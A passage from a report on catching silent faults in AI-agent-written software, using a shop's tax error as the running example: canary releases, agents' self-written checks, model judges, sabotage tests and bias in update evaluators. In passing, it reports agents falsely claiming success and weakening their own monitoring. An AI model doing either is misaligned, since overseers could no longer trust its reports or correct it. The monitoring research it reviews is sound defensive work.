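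A larger canary gives an answer sooner, but it doesn't reduce the harm, because more customers pay the wrong tax each day. The conventional test needs about 18 days with 10% of orders and about 6 days with half of all orders. By the end of the test, about 1,600 customers have paid the wrong tax with the 1% canary, 1,800 with the 10% canary and 3,200 with the 50% canary.

Even these times are too optimistic. Customers may not ask for a refund until the shoes have arrived and they have looked at the receipt, so the first days of a canary would produce almost no refund requests to compare. And no shop would keep 99% of its servers on an old version for five months. Once the release reaches every server, no control group is left. When the next version comes out, both groups contain the tax error, so comparing them can't reveal it.

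Staged release therefore often finds large or common faults within minutes, but it is poor at finding rare wrong results. In this case, the error is hard to detect mostly because refund requests are an indirect and noisy sign of wrong tax. Recomputing the correct tax on every canary order could find the error on the first day.

### When agents release many times a day

Agents make staged release harder by leaving less time for each comparison. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify had to revise its monitoring and rollback capacity as the number of changes grew. Google notes that a company that releases 20 times a day needs much shorter canaries than one that releases weekly, and strongly advises running only one canary at a time.

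If the shop followed this advice with 20 releases a day, each 1% canary could last at most 72 minutes and would receive about 100 orders. A fault that affects at least 3% of orders would have a 95% chance or better of affecting at least one of those 100. But the tax error affects only 1 order in 200, so 61% of such canaries would include no orders with the wrong tax, and even a perfect check of their orders would miss the error.

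A company can save time by putting several changes into one release. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, releases roughly every hour. *30 to 70 PRs a day* (Fong Jones, 2026) reports that it makes 12 to 14 releases and merges about 70 changes a day, of which one to three need a revert or rework. A release therefore carries five or six changes on average. When a health check fails, somebody has to find the change responsible, and the rollback removes the good changes too. The next version also follows within the hour, which allows a quick repair but leaves little time to notice a fault that develops slowly.

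Honeycomb puts risky work by agents behind feature flags, which are settings that turn new code on for selected users, so engineers can expand or withdraw one change without affecting the others in the release. The company also plans to give each change its own waiting period. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes, so its experience so far doesn't suggest that making more changes must make each one more dangerous. Customers still experience more incidents in total.

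*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) reports less favorable results, though they come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions. In its model of a highly capable team, AI-generated code raises the share of releases that fail from 1.8% to 3.2%. Recovery takes 24 to 45% longer, depending on the team, partly because each failed release contains more changes.

The alternative is to let releases overlap, as Cloudflare does with the system that runs its customers' programs. In one week of April 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of this system. They spread across the network in waves, often while the release before or after was also spreading.

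Overlapping releases can spoil the comparison. Suppose version 11 of the shop's software is on 10% of the servers when version 12 starts on 1%. Version 12 normally includes version 11's changes, so if its error rate is higher than version 10's, either set of changes could be the cause. The shop could compare version 12 with version 11 instead, but that control group is smaller and may disappear if version 11 is faulty. It would be easier to delay version 12 until version 11 has passed, although agents can then write changes faster than the shop can safely release them.

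### Changes that skip the staged release

A canary group can't catch a fault if the change reaches every user at once. Cloudflare already released software in careful stages when it had two large outages in late 2025, but changes to settings skipped that process and reached 90% of its servers within seconds. The faulty bot-detection file in the November outage spread this way. In December, engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability, and a change to an internal security tool took down 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. A canary group would probably have exposed both faults, since they caused obvious failures soon after the change arrived.

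Cloudflare then built a system called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change and releases it in stages, with health checks and automatic rollback. In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that most internal configuration changes no longer reached the network instantly. Teams that discover another dangerous kind of setting can add it to Snapstone. This is a sensible fix, but it protects only the settings that someone has added.

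An agent with permission to run commands on the live system can bypass a staged release in the same way, for instance by changing the tax rate in a settings file that all the shop's servers read. It is safest to let the agent submit changes to the release system but not apply them. For stored data, the shop could run the agent's script on 100 products first and compare them with the intended result before correcting the other several thousand.

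Emergencies are the difficult exception, because a company sometimes needs to block an attack or restore a broken service within seconds. Cloudflare has kept special procedures for urgent access. If agents may use such procedures whenever they consider a problem urgent, they can end up using them for ordinary changes. The company can require a person to grant access each time, and it can still apply the emergency change to a few servers for a minute before the rest. Even a minute would have been long enough to see that websites were returning error pages.

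## Continuous checks on what the system produces

A staged release takes months to reveal the shop's tax error because it relies on customers to complain. A monitor can read the orders themselves, and it can continue after the release has reached every server. To do this, it needs something to compare the orders with. The main kinds of check differ in what that is:

| Kind of check | What it compares | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
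|---|---|---|---|
| Condition that must always hold | Each record with a fixed rule | A wrong result that satisfies the rule | A legitimate case that the rule's author forgot, such as a free gift |
| Outcome check | The result of a task with the intended result | An error in a part of the result that the check doesn't examine | A task that fails for an outside reason, such as an expired bank card |
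| Normal range | A statistic with its own past values | A small change, or an error that was already there | A holiday sale |
| Independent calculation | Each result with a second calculation of it | A mistake in both calculations | A difference in rounding |
| Old version | The results of both versions for the same input | An error that both versions make | A difference that the edit was meant to cause |
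| Language-model judge | A sample of outputs with the model's idea of a good one | A wrong result that looks normal | An unusual but correct result |

### Conditions and normal ranges

The shop could check that every order's total equals the prices plus the tax, and that every tax rate is legal. An order for children's shoes without a category passes both checks, because the standard rate is legal and the code adds it correctly. A third check, that every product sold has a category, would flag the first affected order. Each check takes a few lines of code, but to write the third, someone has to anticipate that a product might lack a category.

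*FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to derive conditions from a program's existing tests. One example is a function in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The function should list the items stored under an entry, but a hypothetical bug makes it always return an empty list. ZooKeeper's tests still pass, and the one the paper shows for this function covers only empty entries. A derived checker can keep its own count of the items the program adds and removes, and compare this count with every list the function returns.

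The method produced 334 checkers from 400 tests of four large Java programs, and 300 of the checkers were correct on tests not used to build them. A checker that misses one way of adding items will miscount them, so it may flag a correct list or accept a wrong one. The checkers slowed the least affected program by up to 2.7% and the most affected by up to 40.3%. A mistake in a test can also carry over to the checker derived from it. If the shop's agent had written a test that expects the standard rate for a blank category, the checker would enforce that rate on every live order.

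A check on normal ranges needs only records of past behavior, so it can detect problems that nobody predicted, but only if they are large. Suppose the average order costs 100 euros, the standard tax rate is 20% and the reduced rate is 5%. Wrongly charging the standard rate instead of the reduced rate on 1 order in 200 adds 15 euros to each affected order and raises the average tax per order by 7.5 cents. If most products carry the standard rate, that is an increase of about 0.4%, which ordinary differences between a Monday and a Saturday would probably hide.

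Figures for both misses and false alarms are rare, but some exist for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla runs speed tests every few hours during development and compares the results before and after each change. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) examines a year of alerts in 3,912 groups. Engineers had marked 12.5% of the groups as false and had not yet decided about another 31.2%. In 6.8%, an engineer had added an alert by hand because the system had missed a change. The true share of misses must be higher, since this figure includes only those that somebody noticed. Live traffic is less regular than a repeated speed test, so the same method would probably do worse on it.

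A range check is more useful if its alarm identifies the change that caused it. *AIM* (2026) describes software that automatically adds indexes to live databases to speed up searches. A separate program tracks the average processor time of each type of query. If an index that the software added increases this time, the program flags that index for removal.

### Comparison with the old version

Running the old and new versions on the same inputs works best when an edit shouldn't change any results, for instance when an agent only reorganises the code. In shadow deployment, both versions receive live inputs, but only the old version's answers take effect. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested shadow deployment on software for embodied agents, such as robots. Under live timing, some new versions retried their actions more often than the old ones, which tests in isolation had not revealed.

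This method doesn't suit the shop's edit, which was meant to change the tax on children's shoes. The old and new versions would disagree on every pair of children's shoes that the new version taxes correctly. If the old code charged the standard rate on all shoes, the two versions would give the same result for exactly those children's shoe orders that are now taxed wrongly.

### Language models as judges

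A language model can judge outputs that are hard to write rules for, such as a digest or a chat with a customer, but its accuracy depends heavily on what it is given to read. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the work of a simulated support desk, including four types that left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged 34 to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. This was no better than chance, because the matching correct runs had the same text and the judge flagged them just as often. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

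Real systems have been harder to check. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automatic checks on a coffee brand's ordering agent with the findings of people who read the same test conversations. The gate that decides whether a conversation passes caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in a larger one. Much of this failure occurred because the language-model judge often described a problem in a note that the gate did not use. But the judge was also poor at noticing wrong prices and totals, because it didn't compare the amount in the conversation with the contents of the cart.

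*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for runs in which an agent wrongly claimed success. When each method was limited to flagging 10% of all runs, the best language-model judge found 13% of the false successes and a small conventional classifier found 72%, though half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

Calling a model for every output also costs money. Wu's monitor for the personal assistant first applies five fixed rules to the texts the assistant sends, and calls a language model only if a rule fires. In an offline trial, the rules caught all six examples of known fabrications but none of four new kinds, so the model would never have been called to check the new ones. On its first day in the live system, the monitor raised a false alarm over star ratings because one rule flagged their repeated lines as meaningless filler.

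At the shop, a judge that read 1% of orders would see about ten wrong ones a day. But it would not recognize 20% tax on children's shoes as an error unless it had the tax rules and could tell that the shoes were for children. When a question has an exact answer, a calculation is cheaper and more reliable than a judge.

### Recomputing the tax on every order

The shop's best option is an outcome check that recalculates the tax on each finished order and compares the two amounts. If the second calculation is right and the 0.5% of orders with the wrong tax arrive at random, the chance that 1,000 orders include none of them is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. The 1% canary supplies 1,000 orders in half a day, and the first wrong one is on average the 200th, after about two and a half hours. This check is much faster than the test on refund requests, which needed 160 days, because a single wrong order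 is direct evidence of an error.

However, the check can catch the error only if somebody thought to check the tax and did not copy the same mistake into the check. If the second calculation reads the same blank category and also falls back on the standard rate, the two amounts agree on every order, and the check will always miss the error, however many orders it reads.

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a real case of this, involving two public catalogues of satellites and space debris. One program counted the objects that were still in orbit according to only one of the catalogues. A second program, written in a different language, counted them again from a reorganised copy of the data. Both got 932, but the correct number was about 220. The two programs shared a list of status codes that meant "gone" and treated every other code as "still in orbit",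 including the code for a spacecraft that had docked with another. This is the same kind of error as charging the standard rate whenever a category is missing.

Rovai then gave the faulty code to three Claude models and asked for a second way to calculate the count. Some requests called for an independent calculation, and some prohibited sharing code with the original. Of 75 attempts, 72 again gave 932. Even when the instructions included the catalogue's definitions of its codes, 29 of 30 attempts gave 932. Only one attempt would have exposed the mistake, because it stopped and listed the codes it could not classify. The experiment covers one task and one company's models, which could not look anything up, but it suggests that asking an agent for an independent check is a poor way to get one.

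Separate calculations remain useful against ordinary programming errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) took 48 programs that agents had written from the same specification and ran them on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their errors were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Yet voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

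Whoever writes the shop's check should therefore start from the tax authority's rules, without looking at the agent's code. The check should also get the product type from a source other than the supplier's category field, such as a list that a person has reviewed.

The check needs a third result for orders it cannot classify. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes writing a contract for each agent's behavior and comparing every live run with it. Under this contract, a failed lookup never counts as a zero or a "no", and the agent must withhold its conclusion or pass the case to a person. Song has not tested the method in a controlled experiment, but the rule suits the shop. If the check can't find out what a product is, it should report the order as unchecked, and a sudden rise in unchecked orders should raise an alarm.

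Most false alarms would probably come from rounding, discounts and orders placed just as a rate changes. If these trigger an alarm on 1 order in 10,000, staff would receive 20 false alarms a day. After the full release, the tax error would produce about 1,000 real alarms a day, which staff would notice unless they had already started ignoring alarms.

### Checks that agents write for their own programs

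A company could ask the agent to write runtime checks along with its code. The best evidence on how well this works comes from *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026). In the experiment, an agent writes a program that carries out a task without calling a language model at every step. The agent runs the program, studies its failures and revises it, keeping a new version only if it performs the task better.

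The five tasks are playing the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, playing the survival game Craftax, adding and removing servers for a simulated online service, and compiling a daily report from the simulated apps in the AppWorld test suite. OpenAI's Codex, using the model GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote the programs for the main results. Agents based on six other models repeated parts of the study.

The agent had instructions to write down what each rule in its program relies on and to add a check for each of these assumptions. Each check runs at every step and reports that its assumption held, that it failed, or nothing. In most of the tasks, a check raises an alarm once its assumption has failed at least three times and more often than it has held.

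Cao and colleagues then froze the programs and changed the environment without notice. For example, new servers took 15 minutes to start instead of three, or an app began to write dates with the day first. Separate AI sessions that had not seen the programs wrote most of the changes, and the researchers kept a change only if the task was still possible. Each program ran ten times under each change. A program counted as failing if it kept less than half its original score, and a check missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than five of the ten runs.

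The researchers also called the agent back after failures, whether or not an alarm had gone off, without telling it what had changed. A repair succeeded if the program regained at least half of its original score. This gives two measures:

- Miss rate = failures without an alarm / all failures
- Missed and repaired = failures without an alarm that the agent repaired when called / all failures

The second measure leaves out failures that the agent couldn't have repaired anyway, so it counts only what a company loses through poor detection.

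For comparison, the researchers applied two other detectors to the same runs. The outcome rule raises an alarm if the number of successes in a run, such as rescued divers, falls below half of the program's usual average. The general monitor learns the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs and raises an alarm when the program leaves them. These are the miss rates for Codex's programs:

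| Task | Failures | Agent's own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Adding and removing servers | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The agent's own checks missed at least half of the failures in four of the five tasks. In three of those four, a one-line rule about the outcome missed only 7 to 9%. The fourth, AppWorld, has no outcome rule because the program can't determine whether its report is correct. In the fifth task, Craftax, the agent's checks missed fewer than half of the failures, but there were only eight, and the general monitor was useless because it also raised an alarm on 68% of ordinary days.

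Codex could have repaired most of the failures its checks missed. Failures that its checks missed but it could repair made up 48% of failures in Seaquest (under a second set of changes), 64% in the server task and 89% in AppWorld. For two weaker open models, the share in the server task was only about 10% because most of their repairs failed, so better detection would have helped them little.

Cao and colleagues estimated the effect of the misses by replaying ten-day Seaquest deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. Without repair, the failing programs achieved 35% of their normal result. Calling the agent whenever its own checks raised an alarm increased this to 46%, and using the general monitor increased it to 81%. A perfect repairer that still depended on the agent's own checks would have scored only one percentage point higher than the real one.

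The exact miss rates are uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures. Five of Seaquest's 25 changes accounted for 187 of the 295 failures across all programs. In a pooled analysis that allowed for this, only AppWorld's miss rate was clearly above one half.

### Why the agents' checks missed so much

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and rescues divers. One of Codex's programs checks that touching a diver adds one to the number of divers on board. One of the changes makes divers swim away from the submarine. The submarine then never touches a diver, so the check reports nothing even though rescues fall from 3.6 per run to zero. The shop would make the same mistake if it checked only that products marked as children's shoes carry the reduced rate, because children's shoes with no category would never trigger the check.

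To test whether this was the general problem, the researchers kept the programs unchanged and added statistics from the run records to the checks, such as how often the number of divers on board changes. With 32 statistics chosen at random, the miss rate fell to 4% in both Seaquest and the server task, and to 15% in Kangaroo. Statistics unrelated to the change made almost no difference. The records therefore contained the evidence, but the agents' checks covered too little of it.

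Counting how often each check applies would have helped too. Limits on how often each assumption failed, based on 20 ordinary runs, still missed 61% of the Seaquest failures. Adding limits on how often each assumption held reduced the miss rate to 15%. These settings were chosen after the data had been seen, but the same rule missed only 11 to 20% with other programs by Codex. The shop could record how many orders each check examines per day. If the check on children's shoes normally examines 4,000 orders and suddenly examines 3,000, somebody should find out why.

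The instructions were also part of the problem. Outside AppWorld, they left out that the program would run unattended and that an alarm would call the agent back. Cao and colleagues had Codex write 16 new Seaquest programs with one paragraph added to the instructions. In it, they explained that the game might change in unforeseen ways and that only a failed assumption could bring the agent back to repair the program.

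The miss rate was 6% with the paragraph and 69% for 16 new programs written without it. All of the programs written with the paragraph, and none of the others, checked that rescues kept happening within a certain time. Without these progress checks, their miss rate would have been 70%. In AppWorld, a similar paragraph reduced the miss rate from 95% to 0%. The programs there couldn't determine whether a report was right, so they compared answers that should agree. For example, they requested a filtered list from an app, then filtered the full list themselves and compared the two.

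The new paragraph stated the purpose of the checks and also warned the agent about changes. In AppWorld, the standard instructions already said that nobody would check the reports and that a failed assumption would raise an alarm, but this was evidently not enough. The study doesn't show which part of the new paragraph made the difference.

The paragraph did little to help three open models in AppWorld. Qwen3.8-27B missed 84% of failures with it and 94% without it, Mistral-Medium-3.5 missed 87% with it and 51% without it, and gemma-4-31B missed 100% with it and 86% without it. Mistral's 51% was low only because half of its programs raised an alarm every day.

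### The price of noticing every change

The general monitor missed few failures in three of the tasks, but it often raised false alarms. When the program still worked after a change, the monitor raised an alarm 69% of the time in Seaquest, 58% in Kangaroo and 52% in the server task. The outcome rule did so in at most 11% of these cases. A busy company using the general monitor would have to investigate after most changes in its surroundings, including many harmless ones.

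Whether a general monitor is worthwhile depends on the cost of an investigation. In the server task, the general monitor called the agent in 83% of the deployments with a change, while the agent's own checks did so in 42%. The general monitor still gave the better overall result as long as one repair session cost less than 3.7 days of the service's normal work. A session by an agent will usually cost less than that, but waking an engineer at night has other drawbacks.

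Asking an agent to watch everything makes this worse. When the researchers told Codex to have its Seaquest monitors record every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of ordinary runs. A general-purpose language model that monitored the server task by reading daily summaries did no better. In 57% of the deployments in which Codex's program later failed, the language model reported a change before anything had changed.

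### From a changed environment to a changed program

Cao and colleagues changed a program's environment but not the program itself, so their results apply most directly to the services around the one an agent edits. For example, if an agent alters the format of the shop's order records, the invoice program's environment changes without notice, and its checks are in the same position as those in the study.

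Problems in the edited program itself should be easier to detect in one respect, because the owner knows when the change happened and can compare the results with records from the old version. But the agent may rewrite the checks during the same task and build the same misunderstanding into the program and the checks, as the models did in Rovai's experiment. The programs and checks in Cao and colleagues' study stayed fixed after deployment, so the study can't show how often this would happen.

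The failures were also much larger than the shop's. To count as a failure, a program had to lose more than half of its score, and the outcome rule looks for a drop of that size. The tax error affects 0.5% of orders and doesn't reduce the number of completed orders, so a rule that counted them would never raise an alarm. AppWorld is the closest match, because a report can arrive on time and still be wrong. The general monitor missed most failures there, but comparing answers that should agree worked, and recomputing the tax uses the same idea.

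An owner who asks an agent for checks can easily add a paragraph like the one in the study, saying that nobody will be watching and that the checks must show when the task stops succeeding. The evidence that this helps comes from one agent in a game and a set of simulated apps, and nobody appears to have measured the effect on a real service.

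## Testing whether the checks themselves work

If a check has never raised an alarm, the system may be healthy or the check may be broken, and the lack of alarms does little to show which. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shop's tax check is broken, and a 10% chance each month of a fault that a working check would catch. After a month without an alarm, the chance that the check is broken rises to 11%. The quiet month is therefore very slight evidence that the check is broken, although most owners would find it reassuring.

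### Checks that cannot fail

In the personal assistant's system, 67 of the governance checks ran empty code for months and passed every time. Wu traced this to a mismatch in a configuration file. The program that ran the checks looked for their code under one field name, but these 67 had it under another, so the program ran nothing and recorded a pass. In an earlier fault, the daily summary counted failed checks but ignored crashed ones, so it could report that every rule held even when some checks had crashed.

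The diagnostic tools used in the backup investigation had a similar weakness. When macOS blocked them, their output was empty, which looked like a normal result. Wu changed the tools to report denied access as a separate result, because it calls for a different response than finding nothing.

A check can also run as written and still pass when it should fail. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined their own published catalogue of 69 agent tasks, each with a check that decides whether the agent has finished. They found 47 defects in checks that had already passed review. In one task, an agent had to repair a set of accounts, and the check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction.

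Another of their checks was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, so it missed any citation to a report that wasn't on the list. It found no citations to examine and passed the document.

A check can pass because it had nothing to examine. Reading it line by line won't reveal this problem, because each condition is correct, so a reviewer has to ask what happens when no data arrives. For example, if the feed of orders to a shop's tax check stops, the check finds no wrong tax and passes. It should first confirm that it has received about as many orders as the shop took.

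### Breaking something on purpose

Wu discovered the 67 empty checks through deliberate sabotage, when a newly added check kept passing after somebody had broken the thing it was meant to protect. For the shop's tax check, such a test could go like this:

1. Write down which alarm should go off, how soon, and who should receive it.
2. Confirm that the system is healthy and the check is quiet. Otherwise, a later alarm could have another cause.
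3. Introduce the violation, such as a test order for children's shoes with 20% tax instead of 5%.
4. Confirm that the alarm reaches the right person and names the right problem.
5. Restore the system, then confirm that the violation is gone and the alarm has cleared.

Wu requires every new check to be tested by sabotage. Besides the empty checks, this exposed some that searched the code for a piece of text and found it in their own source. They would have passed regardless of what the rest of the code contained.

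The shop should also place a test order with the correct tax and confirm that the check does not flag it, since a check that flagged every test order would pass all five steps. Each test also needs a deadline. When Bhardwaj and colleagues undid one of their repairs to see whether a test would detect the change, the program ran forever, so the test never returned a result. They recommend recording a timeout separately from a pass or a failure.

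One successful test is weak evidence that a check will still work next year, because somebody may change the check or the program that runs it. The shop could place a test order with the wrong tax every morning and investigate whenever the check fails to raise an alarm.

A working check can still miss a fault if the program doesn't record any sign of it. In *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 200 systems, each made of several cooperating services, and then injected 13 kinds of fault while simulated users sent requests. The systems did write logs, but only 4.95 to 13.99% of the 1,615 resulting failures, depending on the model, left an explicit sign of the fault in them. Giving the agents a guide to good logging raised the best rate to just 16.53%. The study looked only at logs, so a monitor that measured failed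 requests might have detected more of these faults. But owners of agent-written software should test log alarms with real faults before relying on them.

### Sabotage on a live system

Most deliberate faults can be introduced in a test copy of the system, where a mistake harms nobody. But testing there can't confirm that the live alarm has the right permissions or phone number. For example, three of the assistant's jobs once sent their notifications to a placeholder number for days.

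Engineers have for years used chaos engineering, which means injecting faults into live systems to see whether they recover. *Resilient Microservices* (2025), a review of recovery methods, recommends also using it to confirm that alerts work. It advises starting with a small part of the system and having a rollback ready. The main danger is that the experiment causes an outage, as O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* warns. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* says engineers are responsible for containing the harm to users.

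The safest fault to introduce in the shop is a bad record that belongs to no customer, like the test order above. The warehouse and the accounts have to ignore this order, but the tax check must process it like any other, or the exercise won't show whether the check works.

When a fault has to go into a program or a setting, the shop should limit it to one server with little traffic, choose a quiet hour, and have somebody ready to undo it. A timer should also restore the old version in case that person or the test program fails. *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a review of the practice, describes a separate safety controller that enforces such limits while the experiment runs. The staff on duty need to know about the test, but they should still investigate any alarm that doesn't match the one written down in step 1. The shop should damage only a copy of stored data, because it may be unable to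 recover the original.

### Faults that nobody imagined

Sabotage can test a check only against faults that somebody thought of. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, the checks missed none of 209 deliberately damaged results, but the same kinds of damage had guided the repairs. When the researchers applied new kinds of damage without changing the checks, the checks missed 14 of 60 bad results, or 23.3% (95% confidence interval 14.4% to 35.4%).

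Most of the old damage emptied a file or replaced its text with filler. The new damage kept the structure but removed the content. For example, a data-processing agreement with all the required headings and no text beneath them passed its check. The researchers had already fixed this weakness in a check on another type of document, but not in three similar checks.

Deliberate sabotage can also fail to make the work incorrect. The researchers first counted 21 misses, but when they inspected all of them, they found that 7 were correct verdicts. For instance, one task asked for tests without fixed waiting times, and the sabotage had removed those waiting times along with everything else. The 23.3% figure applies only to these checks and this kind of damage. Still, the result shows that a perfect score on familiar faults is weak evidence that checks will catch unfamiliar ones, and that testing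 a few new kinds of fault is more useful than repeating familiar ones hundreds of times.

### An audit of 15 incidents

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents in the assistant's system to see whether the checks in place at the time could have caught each one, and whether the checks added afterwards would stop it from happening again.

| Question | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Would the existing checks have fully caught it? | 0 of 15 |
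| Did they give a partial early warning? | 2 of 15 |
| Was the cause a kind of problem that no check had considered? | 12 of 15 |
| Do the later checks block this class of failure from returning? | 13 of 15 |

The zero results mostly from how Wu chose the sample, which leaves out any error that a check stopped beforehand. The audit therefore can't show how many errors the checks prevented. To find that out, Wu would have needed a record of every real fault that a check stopped, including those stopped before release.

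The 12 incidents whose cause nobody had considered are more informative. Making the existing checks stricter would not have caught them, because none of them tested for what went wrong. Silent failures also kept appearing in new forms, at a roughly constant rate, while the number of checks grew during the study.

The result of 13 out of 15 classes probably overstates how well the checks will do in future. Wu counted classes that the new checks at least half blocked, and the people who built the checks also judged them. In a separate exercise, they injected 16 faults, 10 copied from past incidents and 6 aimed at suspected gaps. The checks caught all 16 only after the exercise had led to new ones. These results support using checks to keep known errors from coming back, much as Meta does when it replays its health checks against past releases. They give little reason to expect the checks to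 catch new kinds of error.

### Model judges with the same faults as the system

A model judge and the program around it also need testing. Wu added a daily "observer", a model that criticises the messages the assistant sent the day before. It found real problems, including a fabrication and two bugs in its own program. But it at first had a wrong file path, the same kind of fault that had disabled other jobs. The way the program sampled the text also led the observer to report that a complete message had been cut off.

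The judge may also share the blind spots of the model it judges. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge can approve errors that models from its own family consistently fail to recognise. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), Kuai, Jiang and colleagues tested this more broadly with 18 models from six families. They first measured which pairs of models failed the same questions more often than the questions' difficulty would explain. Three of the models then judged answers to a separate set of questions. The more errors a judge shared with a model, the less reliable its approval of that model's answers tended to be, with a rank correlation of about 0.5.

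Some recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also shared errors with one another, so using a judge from a different company does not guarantee that its errors will be independent. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges that shared errors with the others or with the model under review. This raised the three judges' combined accuracy from 84.7% to 88.2%, but simply giving more weight to the more accurate judges achieved 88.1%.

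Model judges may also favor writing that resembles their own. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but an uncalibrated model judge ranked them far below GPT-5.2's.

These faults do more damage when an agent acts on the judge's reports. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a judge wrote reports on 1,080 answers to instructions with requirements that a program can verify, such as a word limit. The judge saw only the answers. After the original model revised its answers using the reports, the share of requirements met, as measured by the program, fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise without a report, the share rose to 87%. The judge's reports led the model to fix 90 requirements but break 331 that it had already met.

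In a test with 300 of the answers, the share kept falling over three rounds of feedback, from 85.1% to 68.3%. Few companies would hide the whole task from a judge, but many might leave out the rules the agent has to follow. When the judge saw the user's request without the detailed requirements, the share still fell by 8 percentage points. If the shop's judge didn't have the tax rules, its feedback could lead the agent to replace a correct rate with a wrong one.

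### Adopting updates on a biased score

Some agents revise their own instructions, memory or tools, and keep a revision if an evaluator scores it higher than the old version. Suppose a revision makes the shop's customer-service agent write longer, more confident replies that solve fewer problems. If the evaluator is a model that gives higher scores to confident writing, it may score the revision as an improvement, and the agent would then keep it.

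Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, studied this problem in a simulation, with random numbers in place of real agents, judges and tasks. Lonkar defines the evaluator's bias as:

b = average improvement according to the evaluator − average improvement according to a reference procedure

The reference procedure is a more trustworthy measurement, such as grading by people who don't know which version they are reading. If the judge scores the new replies 0.15 higher than the old ones on a scale from 0 to 1, and the graders score them 0.10 lower, b is 0.25.

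Lonkar compared two rules for adopting an update:

- The naive rule takes the improvement the evaluator measured, subtracts a margin for chance, and adopts the update if at least 0.05 remains.
- The calibrated rule also subtracts the largest plausible bias, which it estimates from a separate sample of tasks scored by both the evaluator and the reference procedure.

Both rules also reject an update if a protected ability might have declined by more than 0.20. Each simulated campaign contained ten updates, and each update had an even chance of being good (a true improvement of 0.25) or harmful (a true decline of 0.10). Lonkar ran 3,000 campaigns for each level of bias and counted those in which a rule adopted at least one harmful update:

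| Bias b | Apparent effect of a harmful update | Naive rule | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 0.25 | +0.15 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

The second column explains most of the result. The naive rule fails once the bias is large enough to lift a harmful update above the threshold of 0.05. The three exceptions were probably campaigns with no harmful updates, since chance alone would produce about three such campaigns in 3,000. More data did not help the naive rule, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the biased score. The rule gave the same 2,997 with 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 observations per measurement.

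The calibrated rule needs a lot of data. With 5,000 observations in each sample, it adopted only 53 to 76% of the good updates, depending on the bias, but with 20,000 it adopted all of them. Reliably detecting smaller improvements can require more than 67,000 calibration observations for a single measurement of the first update, according to Lonkar's deliberately cautious formula. That is far more than most companies could have people grade.

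The calibration tasks also have to resemble the tasks used to judge the update. In another simulation, the bias was 0.05 on the calibration tasks but 0.25 on the tasks used for judging, and the calibrated rule adopted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns. The shop would have this problem if its graders saw only simple questions about delivery times while the agent's new style caused most of its harm in refund disputes.

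Calibration also fails if the agent can alter the evaluator or the reference scores. Agents have weakened their own monitoring in practice, so an agent should not have write access to its monitors or to their settings and records.

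## Reports from users and people who watch the output

A person who reads the output can notice a fault that nobody thought to write a check for. Wu estimates that people found about 70% of the silent failures in the personal assistant's system this way, while the tests and checks kept passing. The first clue was often a simple remark, for example that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived.

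The share is a rough estimate from one system, and Wu concedes that it may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Wu made the reading a weekly half-hour routine, with no coding allowed, to check how many alerts are noise, how late messages arrive, how much information they contain and how good the answers are. Wu kept finding more silent failures this way than the automated checks did.

People also find many faults at large companies. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* that engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Automatic monitors reported the rest. The data end in February 2024, when many of the AI services were new and used monitors designed for other software, so people's share may have fallen since.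 In the AI services, 6.6% of people's reports were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of the monitors'. But engineers resolved the monitors' reports faster, partly because these often came with instructions for fixing the problem.

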